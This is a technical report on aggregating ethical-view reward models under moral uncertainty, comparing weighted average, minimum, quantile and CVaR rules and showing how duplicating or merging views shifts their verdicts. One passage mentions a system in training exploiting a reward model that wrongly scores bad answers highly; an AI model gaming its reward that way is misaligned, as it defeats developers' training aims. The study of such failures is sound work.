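# How counting and grouping ethical theories changes quantile and CVaR aggregation of reward models

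## Ethical views as reward models, and the rules that combine them

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about what one ought to do that would remain even if one knew all the relevant facts. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) gives the example of Alice, who could spend £20 on a restaurant meal or on bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. Alice knows what the money would do in either case, but she doesn't know what she ought to do because she is unsure how strong her obligations to distant strangers are.

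Developers face a similar difficulty when they decide which ethical view an AI system should learn from. Some researchers have proposed avoiding this choice by building one scoring model for each view, combining the scores, and training the system on the result. Someone then has to list the views, and could include utilitarianism once, twice in slightly different versions, or as part of a broader entry on consequences. This decision may change the answer the system learns to give, depending on the rule that combines the scores.

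### Credence and choiceworthiness

MacAskill and colleagues use the word choiceworthiness for the strength of the reasons that a moral theory gives for choosing an option. If the theory is precise enough, a number can represent this strength. A credence is the probability that a decision-maker gives to a theory. Szabo and Modgil (2026) formalize both in *Accounting for Context*. A theory t is a function that assigns a real number t(a) to each action a, and a credence function assigns each theory t a number c(t) between 0 and 1, with the credences summing to 1. They let credences express either one person's confidence in the theories or the share of a population that endorses each.

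Maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC) means choosing the action with the highest credence-weighted average, Σ c(t) × t(a). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* motivates it with a case about animals. Suppose someone has 49% credence that the members of some species have moral standing, and could do something that benefits a human very slightly but harms those animals massively. My Favourite Theory, the rule of following the theory in which one has most credence, permits the act, because the person has 51% credence in the theory that the animals lack standing. MEC also takes the size of the stakes into account. If the act has a choiceworthiness of, say, +1 on that theory and −100 on the other, its expected choiceworthiness is 0.51 × 1 − 0.49 × 100 = −48.49, which is worse than the 0 of doing nothing. Philosophers also object that My Favourite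 Theory's verdict changes with how one counts theories, a problem that MEC is often thought to avoid.

### From a view to a reward model

A reward model takes a question and an answer and returns a numerical score. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) describes the usual pipeline. Developers collect comparisons between pairs of answers, fit a reward model to them, and then train the AI system against that model. They commonly fit the reward model using the Bradley–Terry model, in which a judge is more likely to pick answer A over answer B the more A's score exceeds B's. In the last step, the system generates answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

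An ethical view can enter this pipeline through the comparisons. Anthropic, for example, has had annotators judge answers against explicit principles of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. If each principle has its own judge, the developer gets several sets of scores, and *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* therefore treats principles as voters. It requires, at minimum, that any method of combining the scores give the higher reward to an answer that is better on every principle. Every rule defined below meets this requirement when applied directly to the scores, so the requirement does not determine which rule to use.

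A 2023 proposal shows the idea in a small and now dated form. Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023), in *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, fine-tuned three copies of DeBERTa-v3, a modest language model even then, on the utilitarianism, deontology and virtue portions of ETHICS, a dataset of moral judgments by crowdworkers. The three resulting models produced their numbers in quite different ways:

- The utilitarian model returned a score directly.
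- The deontological model read the words "I am a human" followed by a description of the action, and its estimated probability that the action was permissible became the score.
- The virtue model picked the most probable of 695 character-trait words for the action, and the score was the positive or negative sentiment of that word in an existing lexicon.

It makes no sense to add scores of such different kinds directly, so Takeshita and colleagues adapted a procedure that Kyle Bogosian set out in 2017. The first step merges theories whose scores are already comparable. The merged theory receives the sum of their credences, and its choiceworthiness is the credence-weighted average of theirs. The second step converts theories that only rank options into numerical ones, by scoring each option as the number of options it beats minus the number that beat it. The third step divides each theory's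 scores by their standard deviation across the actions under consideration, which gives all theories the same spread. The last step applies MEC. They gave the three theories equal credence because a survey of philosophers had found roughly equal support for consequentialism (32%), deontology (31%) and virtue ethics (37%).

The combination was correct on 82.3% of short items from the commonsense-morality part of ETHICS, which none of the three models had been fine-tuned on. Alone, the utilitarian model was correct on 76.5%, the deontological model on 71.5% and the virtue model on 77.1%. Three doctoral students in philosophy agreed with the combined verdict on 14 of 16 pairs of sentences, and with Delphi, a system trained on commonsense judgments, on 13 of 16. These results are limited. The crowdworkers behind the utilitarian data rated the well-being of the person in the sentence, whereas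 utilitarianism counts everyone an action affects, and Takeshita and colleagues did not test moral dilemmas. Agreement with common sense is also a doubtful measure of a system meant to improve on it. Takeshita and colleagues used the combined score only to rank actions and did not train a further model on it.

Others have used such scores for training. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* had trained agents in simple environments with credence split across ethical theories, and it identified incomparable reward functions as a technical obstacle. In *Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making*, Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan (2025) prompted a general language model instead of using purpose-built ones. They told it to give full credence to one of five views (consequentialist, deontological, virtue, care or social justice ethics) and to divide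 a total belief of 1 among the available actions. The combined beliefs became a training reward for agents in two toy worlds, one of them a grid where a robot fetches milk without waking sleeping babies. They list a weighted average as one way to combine beliefs but chose a method that gives less influence to a view in conflict with the others. The cautious approach discussed below does nearly the opposite, giving a lone objection more influence.

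Prompting has made it easy to add to the list. In *ArGen* (2025), each principle has its own evaluator prompt and score, adjustable weights combine the scores, and developers add a principle by writing another module. *RewardAnything* (2025) presents a reward model that takes its principles in ordinary language, and reports that it follows them about as well as GPT-4.1, a strong general model of the time. With such tools, a reward model for an ethical view may be just a paragraph of instructions, and two such paragraphs can easily describe almost the same view.

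Existing lists of ethical views differ in length for no very deep reason. Takeshita and colleagues used three views because those were the most widely endorsed and had data. Dubey and colleagues sorted the literature into five clusters, each standing for several theories, and revised the clusters to reduce overlap. Anyone who makes such a list chooses, deliberately or not, what counts as one moral theory and what counts as two. This choice is called theory individuation.

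### The average and the tail rules

Suppose the list contains n reward models. Model i has a positive weight wᵢ and gives an answer the score sᵢ, and the weights sum to 1. Let W(x) be the total weight of the models that give the answer a score of x or lower, and let the level α be a number between 0 and 1. Each of four rules combines the scores into one number.

| Rule | Formula |
|---|---|
| Weighted average | Σ wᵢsᵢ |
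| Minimum | the lowest sᵢ |
| Lower quantile at level α | Q = the smallest score x for which W(x) ≥ α |
| Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α | (1/α) × ( Σ wᵢsᵢ over models with sᵢ < Q, plus Q × (α − total weight of those models) ) |

With credences as the weights, the weighted average is expected choiceworthiness. The other three are tail rules, which rank answers by their lowest scores.

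CVaR at level α is the weighted average score of the lowest-scoring models, taken in order from the lowest until their combined weight reaches α. If the last model's full weight would push the total past α, only the part needed to reach α counts. At α = 1, CVaR is the ordinary weighted average of all the models' scores. If α is no larger than the weight of the lowest-scoring model, both CVaR and the lower quantile equal the minimum score.

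Both formulas come from finance. Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, define the lower quantile in this way, and their "tail mean" is the CVaR in the table, where a higher number is better. They also show that expected shortfall and CVaR are the same quantity, which the financial literature reports with the opposite sign because it measures losses. Counting the last item only in part matters because some looser definitions average everything at or below the quantile, which can include far more than the worst α of the weight when there are few models.

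In this report, the worst α share in CVaR is a share of the reward models scoring one fixed answer. Other work on language models may use CVaR differently. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, it is a share of the responses a system generates, all scored by the same reward. The arithmetic is the same, but the question of how to count ethical views arises only when the share is taken over reward models.

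One reason to prefer a tail rule is that an average lets a strong score on one objective make up for a serious failure on another. Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026), in *RVPO*, call this constraint neglect and give the example of correctness offsetting a safety failure. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) raises the same objection to adding rewards together. Another reason is that a system in training can learn to exploit one reward model that mistakenly gives bad answers high scores. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) explains how penalizing disagreement between models guards against this. It places the average and the worst case at opposite ends of a single family of rules, which differ in how pessimistic they are about the true reward. None of these three works is about ethical theories, so they support cautious aggregation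 of moral views only by analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does address moral views, and notes that expected utility theory does not by itself require risk neutrality about choiceworthiness.

The minimum is the most cautious tail rule. It uses only the lowest score, so one model's low score can rule out an option, however small that model's weight. A quantile or CVaR reduces that effect, as do other published rules such as the median and the trimmed mean.

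### A guarded answer and a frank one

This example uses five views with weight 0.2 each: deontology (D), virtue ethics (V), care ethics (C), contractualism (K) and utilitarianism (U). The arithmetic would be the same for any other five. A user asks for advice about a relative's illness. A guarded answer offers general information and gets a mediocre score under all five views. A frank answer is much more useful but discloses something the relative said in confidence, which lowers its score under D.

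| Answer | D | V | C | K | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Frank | 3 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Let α = 0.25. The guarded answer's scores are all 4, so every rule returns 4. The calculations for the frank answer are as follows.

- Weighted average: 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 9 = 0.6 + 7.2 = 7.8.
- Minimum: the lowest score is 3, from D.
- Lower quantile: the models that score the answer 3 or lower have a total weight of 0.2, which falls short of 0.25. The next score up is 9, and W(9) = 1. The quantile is therefore 9.
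- CVaR: the worst quarter of the weight consists of all of D (0.2) and another 0.05 from the models that score 9. The result is (0.2 × 3 + 0.05 × 9) / 0.25 = 1.05 / 0.25 = 4.2.

| Rule | Guarded | Frank | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 4 | 7.8 | Frank |
| Lower quantile, α = 0.25 | 4 | 9 | Frank |
| CVaR, α = 0.25 | 4 | 4.2 | Frank |
| Minimum | 4 | 3 | Guarded |

The frank answer wins on three of the four rules. It leads by 5 points on the quantile but by only 0.2 on the CVaR. The quantile lead is a little misleading, because D's objection has no effect on the quantile. If D gave the frank answer −100 instead of 3, the quantile would still be 9, while the CVaR would fall to (−20 + 0.45) / 0.25 = −78.2. In *Expected Shortfall*, Acerbi and Tasche (2001) make the same criticism of quantiles in finance, that a quantile shows where the worst cases begin but not how bad they are.

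The result also depends on the level α. For any α of 0.2 or more, the CVaR of the frank answer is 9 − 1.2/α, which exceeds 4 only when α is above 0.24. The chosen level of 0.25 is just above that threshold. The quantile jumps from 3 for every α up to and including 0.2 to 9 for every α above it. Acerbi and Tasche (2002) prove in general that CVaR always changes continuously with α, while a quantile need not.

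### What the scores have to have in common

All of these comparisons assume that the scores lie on a common scale, so that a 4 from D and a 4 from U express the same degree of choiceworthiness. This is a strong assumption, especially for tail rules. MacAskill and colleagues distinguish theories whose units can be compared from theories whose levels can be compared. MEC needs only comparable units because it takes an average, but tail rules need comparable levels. Suppose 2 points are added to every score from D, which changes neither D's ranking of the answers nor the differences between its scores. The averages become 4.4 for the guarded answer and 8.2 for the frank one, and the gap stays at 3.8. However, the frank answer's minimum rises from 3 to 5 while the guarded answer's stays at 4, so the frank answer now wins under the minimum.

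Ordinary methods of building reward models do not make score levels comparable across theories. A Bradley–Terry fit depends only on differences between scores, so adding a constant to all of a model's scores does not change its predictions. Dividing by the standard deviation, as Takeshita and colleagues did, equalizes the spread of the scores but does not align the theories' zero points. A developer who wants to apply a tail rule has to set the levels another way, perhaps by telling every evaluator what a score of 4 means. The five-view example assumes this has been done, to isolate the effect of the list of views.

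### Three changes to the list, and two ways to weight it

One change is to add an exact copy of a reward model, which gives every answer the same score as the original. A developer is unlikely to do this on purpose, but it is the clearest case to reason about because the copy adds no moral information.

More realistically, a model may be a near-duplicate of an existing one, with scores that differ only slightly, say by at most a small amount ε on any answer. Two versions of utilitarianism might be near-duplicates, as might two prompts for the same principle. Distinct theories also overlap, but less. In *MoralReason* (An and Du, 2026), a language model chose between two actions in each of 680 difficult scenarios, reasoning in turn as a utilitarian, a deontologist and a virtue ethicist. The verdicts correlated at 0.54 for utilitarianism and deontology, 0.66 for utilitarianism and virtue ethics,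 and 0.73 for deontology and virtue ethics. These correlations are too low for near-duplicates but well above what unrelated views would show.

Merging, or coarsening, replaces several views or principles with one that represents them all. Unlike copying, it requires deciding what score the merged entry should give. One option is a weighted average of the scores it replaces, which Takeshita and colleagues used in the first step of their procedure. Another is to write a broader principle and build a new model from it, in which case the new scores need not match any average of the old ones.

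The effect of these changes on the weights depends on how the developer assigns them. Under credence weighting, each model's weight follows the credence in the view behind it, so the versions of a split view share its original weight. If U appears twice, each version might have 0.1, and the other four views keep 0.2 each. Under equal weight per model, each of the six models now has 1/6, so U's share rises from 1/5 to 1/3 even though no one has become more confident in utilitarianism. If U and K are merged instead, the merged model keeps their combined weight of 0.4 under credence weighting, but under equal weight per model their share falls from 2/5 to 1/4. Credence weighting is more faithful to the theory of moral uncertainty, but it requires the developer to recognize when two entries are versions of one view, which is easy for exact copies and much harder for two prompts that someone wrote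 a year apart.

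## Test cases from moral philosophy

Philosophers first raised the problem of counting theories as an objection to My Favourite Theory, using hypothetical decisions. MacAskill and colleagues describe Sophie, who can kill one person to save ten (option A) or refrain (option B). She has 40% credence in a form of non-consequentialism that forbids the killing and 60% in hedonistic utilitarianism, which judges acts by the pleasure and pain they produce and here requires the killing. My Favourite Theory prescribes A because she has the most credence in utilitarianism. Sophie then learns that hedonistic utilitarianism has two slightly different forms, and she splits her 60% equally between them.

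| Theory | Credence before | Credence after | Prescribes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-consequentialism | 40% | 40% | B |
| Utilitarianism | 60% | (split) | A |
| Utilitarianism, version 1 | | 30% | A |
| Utilitarianism, version 2 | | 30% | A |

Sophie's favourite theory is now non-consequentialism, so the rule prescribes B. But only her list of theories has changed, and she is still 60% sure that she ought to do A. A credence-weighted average would not change if both versions rate the two acts as the original theory did, because their credences still add up to 60%.

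One such case proves that a rule's verdict can depend on how theories are counted, but it doesn't show how often that happens, because whoever writes the case picks the numbers. Suppose a theory with credence u faces a single rival with credence 1 − u, and someone splits the theory into k equal versions. The rival becomes the favourite when u/k < 1 − u, or k > u/(1 − u). This takes two versions if the theory has 60% credence, three at 70%, and ten at 90%. Sophie's case doesn't show whether people's actual moral credences divide that finely.

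### A criterion for counting theories

Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended a more elaborate version of My Favourite Theory in a 2014 article. As MacAskill and colleagues explain, the simple rule goes wrong when the favourite theory permits every option. If a theory with 60% credence permits both A and B, while one with 40% credence forbids only B, the simple rule ranks A and B equally, although A is certainly permissible and B may not be. Gustafsson and Torpman therefore have the decision-maker consult the next most credible theory whenever the favourite doesn't favour either option, and continue down the ranking if there is still a tie. How theories are counted then matters more, because splitting a theory can change the order in which the others are consulted as well as which theory comes first.

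Their answer to the counting problem, which MacAskill and colleagues quote, is that a person should count two theories as one if she is sure they will never prescribe different actions in any choice she faces, and as two otherwise.

There are good reasons to count two theories as one exactly when they agree about every act. A coarser criterion would group theories that sometimes disagree about what to do, and the group would then have no single prescription to follow. A finer one would separate theories over differences that never affect what anyone does. For example, two utilitarians might agree about every act and disagree only about why pleasure is good. If that disagreement split their theory in two, the theory could lose its place as favourite over a purely academic distinction.

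The criterion settles Sophie's case by showing that she miscounted. Unless she is certain that the two forms of utilitarianism will never conflict in a choice she faces, they are two theories, and she should refrain. The count also depends on the person's expectations, not only on the theories' content, so the same pair could count as one theory for a hermit and two for a health minister.

### Tracy's 98 theories

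MacAskill and colleagues accept that this removes the arbitrariness, but they think it creates a bigger problem. Their second character, Tracy, is choosing between two ways to allocate resources. Option A gives a larger total benefit, distributed unequally, and option B gives a slightly smaller total, distributed equally. Tracy has 2% credence in utilitarianism, which favours A, and 98% in prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. She does not know exactly how much more, so she gives 1% credence to each of 98 versions with different weighting functions. All 98 prescribe B here, but they disagree with one another in some very rare cases.

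Those rare cases are enough to make 98 separate theories under the criterion. Utilitarianism, at 2%, is then Tracy's favourite, so she must choose A despite being 98% sure that A is wrong. MacAskill and colleagues think she should obviously choose B, at least if the size of the stakes cannot be compared across theories, as Gustafsson and Torpman hold. If stakes could be compared, the decision might matter far more under utilitarianism than under all of its rivals.

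The same thing can happen with any family of views. Someone might give 2% credence to utilitarianism and divide the rest equally among 100 versions of Kantianism, all of which forbid lying but which differ over, say, when a promise lapses. Each version then has only 0.98%, so if a lie would do slightly more good than the truth, My Favourite Theory requires this person to lie.

### My Favourite Option

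One repair is to compare options instead of theories. The rule My Favourite Option chooses the option most likely to be permissible, which is A for Sophie (60%, on either list) and B for Tracy (98%). MacAskill and colleagues agree that the rule doesn't depend on how one individuates theories, but they reject it because it ignores how wrong an option might be. In their example, Susan is evenly split over whether the welfare of chimpanzees matters. Two of her options are each permissible on one view and extremely wrong on the other, and a third is slightly wrong on both. The third looks like the sensible hedge, but My Favourite Option can never select it because it has no chance of being permissible.

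The rule is also sensitive to how one divides up the options, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Suppose a donor has 40% credence that a gift should go to animals and 60% that it should go to people. If those are the only two options, the rule selects people. If "people" is replaced with two named charities, each with 30% credence, the rule selects animals. This would be a serious problem in a system that chooses among generated answers, where the same advice can be worded in any number of ways.

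The encyclopedia also objects that the rule can rank options in a cycle when it compares them two at a time. This can happen, for example, with three options and three theories that have equal credence.

| Theory | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | X | Y | Z |
| T2 | Y | Z | X |
| T3 | Z | X | Y |

Two of the three theories rank X above Y, two rank Y above Z, and two rank Z above X. Someone who starts with X and follows the rule will swap it for Z, then Z for Y, then Y for X. If every swap loses a little value, this person ends up with X minus the losses, which is worse than X according to all three theories. Philosophers call such a sequence a value pump.

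### Does the objection assume what it denies?

In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson (2022) replies to Tracy's case by asking why anyone should think that Tracy ought to choose B. One possible reason is that B is very probably right, but this reasoning leads to My Favourite Option, which is vulnerable to value pumps. The other is that the 98 versions of prioritarianism belong together as a unit. In that case there is a non-arbitrary way to individuate theories after all, and a defender of My Favourite Theory can adopt it. The Kantian example illustrates this second reason, since it is very natural to describe that person as 98% Kantian.

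A weaker claim is that a theory with a minuscule share of one's credence should not dictate what one does. Gustafsson answers that this is still a form of My Favourite Option and leads to the same cycles, though more rarely, just as requiring a supermajority makes voting paradoxes rarer. An example with 100 options and 100 equally credible theories confirms this. The first theory ranks the options in order from 1 (best) to 100 (worst), the second starts at 2 and puts option 1 last, the third starts at 3 and puts options 1 and 2 last, and so on. Each option from 1 to 99 then beats the next one on 99 of the 100 theories, and option 100 beats option 1 by the same margin. The result is a complete cycle in which each step has a larger majority behind it than B has in Tracy's case.

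He also considers the objection that fine counting is biased against theories with an arbitrary element, such as the exact weighting in prioritarianism, because nobody will have much credence in any one version of such a theory. He replies that arbitrariness is a fault in a moral theory, so the bias may be justified.

In an earlier, unpublished version of this defence, Gustafsson suggested that MacAskill and colleagues' argument relies on the principle that a conscientious person never does what is almost certainly wrong when an alternative is almost certainly right. They deny this, since the principle conflicts with MEC, which can favour an act that is probably wrong if enough is at stake in the case where it is right. They also accept that their own approach can produce cycles across different choice situations. In their view, whether this leads a person to make a series of choices that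 is worse overall depends on the separate question of whether the person should look ahead and plan.

The disagreement is about whether cycling disqualifies a rule. If it does, Gustafsson's challenge is fair, and the verdict that Tracy should choose B needs other support. Otherwise, one can add up the credence in favor of B without deciding how many theories there are.

### Grouping theories by what can be compared

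Christian Tarsney proposed a coarser rule, which Gustafsson quotes under the name Coarse-Grained My Favourite Theory. It combines theories as far as their content allows comparison, then follows the most credible resulting group. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of comparable content, total utilitarianism values only welfare, while a pluralistic theory might value both welfare and beauty. If a unit of welfare is worth the same on both theories, a person can weigh one theory's verdicts against the other's.

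The coarse-grained rule handles Sophie's case well. If her two forms of utilitarianism are comparable, they form one group with 60% credence, and the rule prescribes A before and after the split. Tracy's 98 versions of prioritarianism would similarly form one group with 98%. MacAskill and colleagues object that if none of Tracy's theories are comparable with each other, the rule again prescribes utilitarianism. The logic is correct, but the supposition is strange, because theories that rate the same benefits by slightly different formulas are among the most likely to be comparable.

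It is more troubling that the choice of groups can now decide the outcome. Suppose someone has 40% credence in deontology, 35% in care ethics and 25% in virtue ethics. If no two of these are comparable, deontology wins. If only care and virtue ethics are comparable, their group wins with 60%. If all three are comparable, they form a single group and the rule becomes MEC. Coarse-Grained My Favourite Theory is therefore the same as the weighted average for reward models on a common scale, as in the earlier five-view example.

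### Why Gustafsson gave up the rule

Gustafsson eventually abandoned My Favourite Theory, for reasons unrelated to counting. His main case in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* involves a person who is evenly split between two theories, T1 and T2, and expects to read a paper that will raise their credence in one of them to, say, 60%. The choice they then face depends on which theory the paper supports.

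| Paper supports | Option | Value on T1 | Value on T2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Up | 5 | 1 |
| T1 | Down | 4 | 4 |
| T2 | Up | 1 | 5 |
| T2 | Down | 4 | 4 |

My Favourite Theory prescribes "up" whichever theory the paper supports. If T1 is true, the paper supports it with probability 0.6, so always going up has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, whereas always going down has a value of 4. The calculation for T2 is the same. The rule therefore commits the person to a plan that is worse on both theories, a result that requires no comparison of values across theories. The plan is worse on both theories whenever the paper shifts credence by less than 25 percentage points.

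My Favourite Option also prescribes "up", as do several methods that rank or rescale each theory's values among the available options before averaging. Gustafsson argues that avoiding comparisons between theories leads either to this failure or to another implausible result. MEC avoids both as long as the exchange rates between theories stay fixed. He thinks these rates are arbitrary, but concludes that MEC might still be the best approach. He still thinks the counting objection can be answered, so the Sophie and Tracy cases are not why he changed his mind.

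Another of Gustafsson's cases, which he uses for a different purpose, shows that tail rules can fail the same test. This time the paper raises one theory's credence to 75%. Going up is worth 5 on the supported theory and 1 on the other, and going down is worth 2 and 6. The minimum is 1 for "up" and 2 for "down", so maximizing the minimum always leads to going down, as does using a lower quantile or CVaR at α = 0.25. On either theory, always going down has an expected value of 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 6 = 3, while always going up has an expected value of 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 1 = 4. Someone who rejects My Favourite Theory for its sequential failures therefore has no reason to expect a tail rule to do better.

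### Applying the criterion to reward models

Under Gustafsson and Torpman's criterion, a developer could almost never count two reward models as one view. A reward model prescribes whichever candidate answer it scores highest, so the developer would have to be certain that the two models would never pick different answers. If two models agree on 99.9% of questions and their disagreements are independent of one another, the probability that they agree on all of 10,000 questions is 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. Two prompts for the same principle would therefore nearly always count as two views, and a list that follows the criterion could grow with every rewording.

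The criterion can also group together models whose differences affect a tail rule. In the five-view example, adding 2 points to every deontological score changed which answer the minimum rule selected. Under the criterion, however, the original and shifted deontological models are the same theory because they prescribe the same answers.

Deleting every model with a small weight would not help either. With a cut-off of 5%, a view with 12% of the weight is kept if it is one model but deleted entirely if it is split into three models of 4% each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar problem with ignoring improbable states of the world, where the result depends on how finely one divides the states.

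The philosophers' cases all hold a view's total credence fixed while its versions multiply, which corresponds to credence weighting. Under equal weight per model, a split can have the opposite effect. If Sophie's two original theories were reward models, each would have a weight of 1/2, and My Favourite Option would be tied between killing and refraining. Splitting utilitarianism into two versions would raise its share to 2/3, and My Favourite Option would then choose killing, whereas the same split made My Favourite Theory stop following utilitarianism.

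## Exact copies of a view: what can be proved

Sophie's and Tracy's cases show that some rules give a different verdict when someone splits a theory. For exact copies, we can prove which rules never do. The proof uses W(x), the total weight of the models that give an answer a score of x or lower.

### Copies that share a view's credence

Suppose a view has weight w and gives some answer the score s. A developer replaces its model with several exact copies whose weights add up to w. The original contributed nothing to W at scores below s and contributed w at s and above, and the copies together do the same. W therefore keeps the same value at every score, so any rule that depends only on W returns the same number. This holds for every answer, so the ranking of the answers doesn't change either.

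All four rules from the five-view example depend only on W:

- The minimum is the lowest score at which W is above zero.
- The lower quantile at level α is the lowest score at which W reaches α.
- The weighted average multiplies each score by the amount that W rises there and adds up the results.
- CVaR at level α is the average of the quantiles at all levels from 0 to α, as Acerbi and Tasche show.

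For example, if two copies of the deontological model D have weight 0.1 each, the frank answer's CVaR is (0.1 × 3 + 0.1 × 3 + 0.05 × 9) / 0.25 = 4.2, the same as with a single copy of weight 0.2. Weights of 0.19 and 0.01 would also give 4.2.

My Favourite Theory lacks this protection because it depends on the largest single credence, and W doesn't record whether a weight of 0.6 belongs to one theory or two. The converse also holds for any rule that scores an answer from its list of weights and scores, ignoring the order of the list. If splitting an entry never changes the result, then combining all the entries with the same score can't change it either, and the combined list contains exactly the information in W. So a rule of this kind is unaffected by copies only if it depends on W alone, which gives a quick test for the rules below.

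The proof assumes that the copies are exact, since near-duplicates change W slightly. It also assumes that lengthening the list doesn't change the scores, but under some ways of normalizing scores for MEC, it does.

### Copies that each get full weight

When every model gets equal weight, each copy of a view increases that view's share of the total. If D appears m times on the list and the other four views appear once each, D's share is m/(m + 4). The guarded answer still gets 4 under every rule. The frank answer's results at α = 0.25 are as follows.

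| Times D appears | D's share | Average | Lower quantile | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 7.8 | 9 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 33.3% | 7.0 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 42.9% | 6.4 | 3 | 3 |
| 20 | 83.3% | 4.0 | 3 | 3 |
| 21 | 84% | 3.96 | 3 | 3 |

One extra copy of D makes the guarded answer win on both the quantile and the CVaR. The average falls by only 0.8. It gives a tie when D appears 20 times and reverses the ranking at 21. The minimum stays at 3 because it ignores weights, so it is the only one of the four rules that exact copies cannot affect under either way of weighting.

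Copying a view that gives the frank answer a high score has the opposite effect. If utilitarianism (U) appears twice, D's share falls to 1/6, and the worst quarter of the weight consists of 1/6 from D and 1/12 from models that give the answer a 9. The CVaR rises from 4.2 to (3/6 + 9/12) / 0.25 = 5.0. The average rises to 8.0, and the quantile stays at 9. Duplicating all five views would change nothing, since each would still have a fifth of the weight. A developer who copies some views more than others is in effect changing the credences, perhaps without noticing.

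The number of copies that a lone objector needs follows from its share. With r other models on the list, the share m/(m + r) reaches α when

m ≥ αr / (1 − α).

At that point the objector's copies fill the whole of the worst α share, so both the quantile and the CVaR equal its score. With four other models and α = 0.25, the formula gives m ≥ 1.33, so D must appear twice. With 19 other models it must appear 7 times, and with 99, 33 times. In short lists of ethical views, like the lists of three and five that researchers have used, it therefore takes the fewest copies of an objector to determine the result.

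The CVaR ranking can reverse before D's share reaches α. When that share, p, is at most α, the frank answer's CVaR is 9 − 6p/α. This drops below 4, and the guarded answer wins, once p exceeds 5α/6. At α = 1, CVaR is the average, so D's share must exceed 5/6, which again takes 21 appearances. The next table shows how many times D must appear for the guarded answer to win at other levels.

| Level α | Lower quantile | CVaR |
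|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 12 | 7 |
| 1 | never | 21 |

When the rival answer has the same score from every model, it never takes more copies to bring the CVaR below that score than to bring the quantile below it, because an average of the quantiles at levels up to α can't exceed the quantile at α. But the CVaR declines more gradually. At α = 0.5, for example, it goes from 6.6 to 5 to 3.9 as D appears once, twice and three times, while the quantile stays at 9 until D appears a fourth time and then drops to 3.

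### How far each rule can move

These results come from one example, but there are general limits. Let R be the difference between an answer's highest and lowest scores. Let τ be the total share gained by the views whose shares grow when the list changes. Listing D twice raises its share from 1/5 to 1/3, so τ = 2/15.

The average can change by at most τR, because in the worst case all the moved weight shifts between the highest and lowest scores. For the second copy of D, the limit is 2/15 × 6 = 0.8, and the average fell by exactly that much.

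CVaR can change by at most τR/α. *Beyond Expected Values* (2026), a paper on planning under risk, gives a short proof of the key step, which is that the CVaRs of two score distributions differ by at most the Wasserstein distance between them divided by α. The Wasserstein distance is the least total movement that turns one distribution into the other, with each piece of weight multiplied by the distance it travels. It equals the average gap between the two distributions' quantiles across all levels from 0 to 1. CVaR averages only the quantiles up to α, so the two CVaRs differ by at most the total gap over those levels, divided by α. That total can't exceed the total over all levels, which is the Wasserstein distance. Here that distance is at most τR.

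No smaller limit holds in general. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) uses a two-point construction to show that related limits are tight, and the same idea works here. Suppose every model gives the same score, and a share τ ≤ α of the weight then moves to a score that is lower by R. The moved weight makes up τ/α of the tail, so the CVaR falls by exactly τR/α. The change is often much smaller than the limit. For the extra copy of U in the five-view example, τ is again 2/15, so the limit is 2/15 × 6 / 0.25 = 3.2, but the CVaR rose by only 0.8. Most of the moved weight went from one model that scores 9 to another, and only the 1/30 that left D changed the CVaR.

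No such limit applies to the quantile, which can jump by the whole of R however little weight moves. Suppose 24 of 99 models score an answer 3 and the rest score it 9. Those 24 have 24.2% of the weight, so the quantile at α = 0.25 is 9. Adding a copy of one of them makes it 25 of 100, and the quantile falls to 3. The CVaR falls only from 3.18 to 3, and the average from 7.55 to 7.5. On a list of n models, one extra copy moves (n − 1)/(n(n + 1)) of the weight, which is less than 1/(n + 1). A longer list therefore limits how much one copy can change the average and the CVaR, but not how much it can change the quantile.

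The CVaR ranking reverses at 2 appearances of D and the average ranking at 21, for two reasons. Dividing by α = 0.25 makes the CVaR four times as sensitive as the average, and the frank answer's lead is smaller on the CVaR. Its lead on the average is 3.8, so 3.8/6, or 63% of the weight, has to move to D before the answers tie. Its lead on the CVaR is only 0.2, so moving 0.2 × 0.25/6, or 0.8% of the weight, is enough. The first share is 76 times the second, with a factor of 4 coming from α and a factor of 19 from the leads. The example is deliberately close to a tie. A developer could check a ranking the same way, by comparing an answer's lead with the most that a plausible change to the list could move both answers' results.

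### Quantiles as software computes them

The invariance proof uses one definition of the quantile, but common software uses a different one by default. The Python numerical libraries NumPy and SciPy each offer at least nine methods, and both default to linear interpolation. The *torch.quantile* function in PyTorch, a library for training neural networks, has the same default. Linear interpolation sorts the n scores, numbers them from 0, and goes to position α(n − 1). If that position falls between two scores, the function returns a point proportionally between them.

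For the original five models, the position is 0.25 × 4 = 1, and the score there is 9, the same as before. When D appears twice, the sorted scores are 3, 3, 9, 9, 9, 9, and the position is 0.25 × 5 = 1.25. The result is a quarter of the way from 3 to 9, or 4.5, so the frank answer still wins. When D appears three times, the position is 1.5, which lies between two scores of 3, so the guarded answer wins. Switching to this method therefore raises the number of appearances of D needed for the reversal from two to three.

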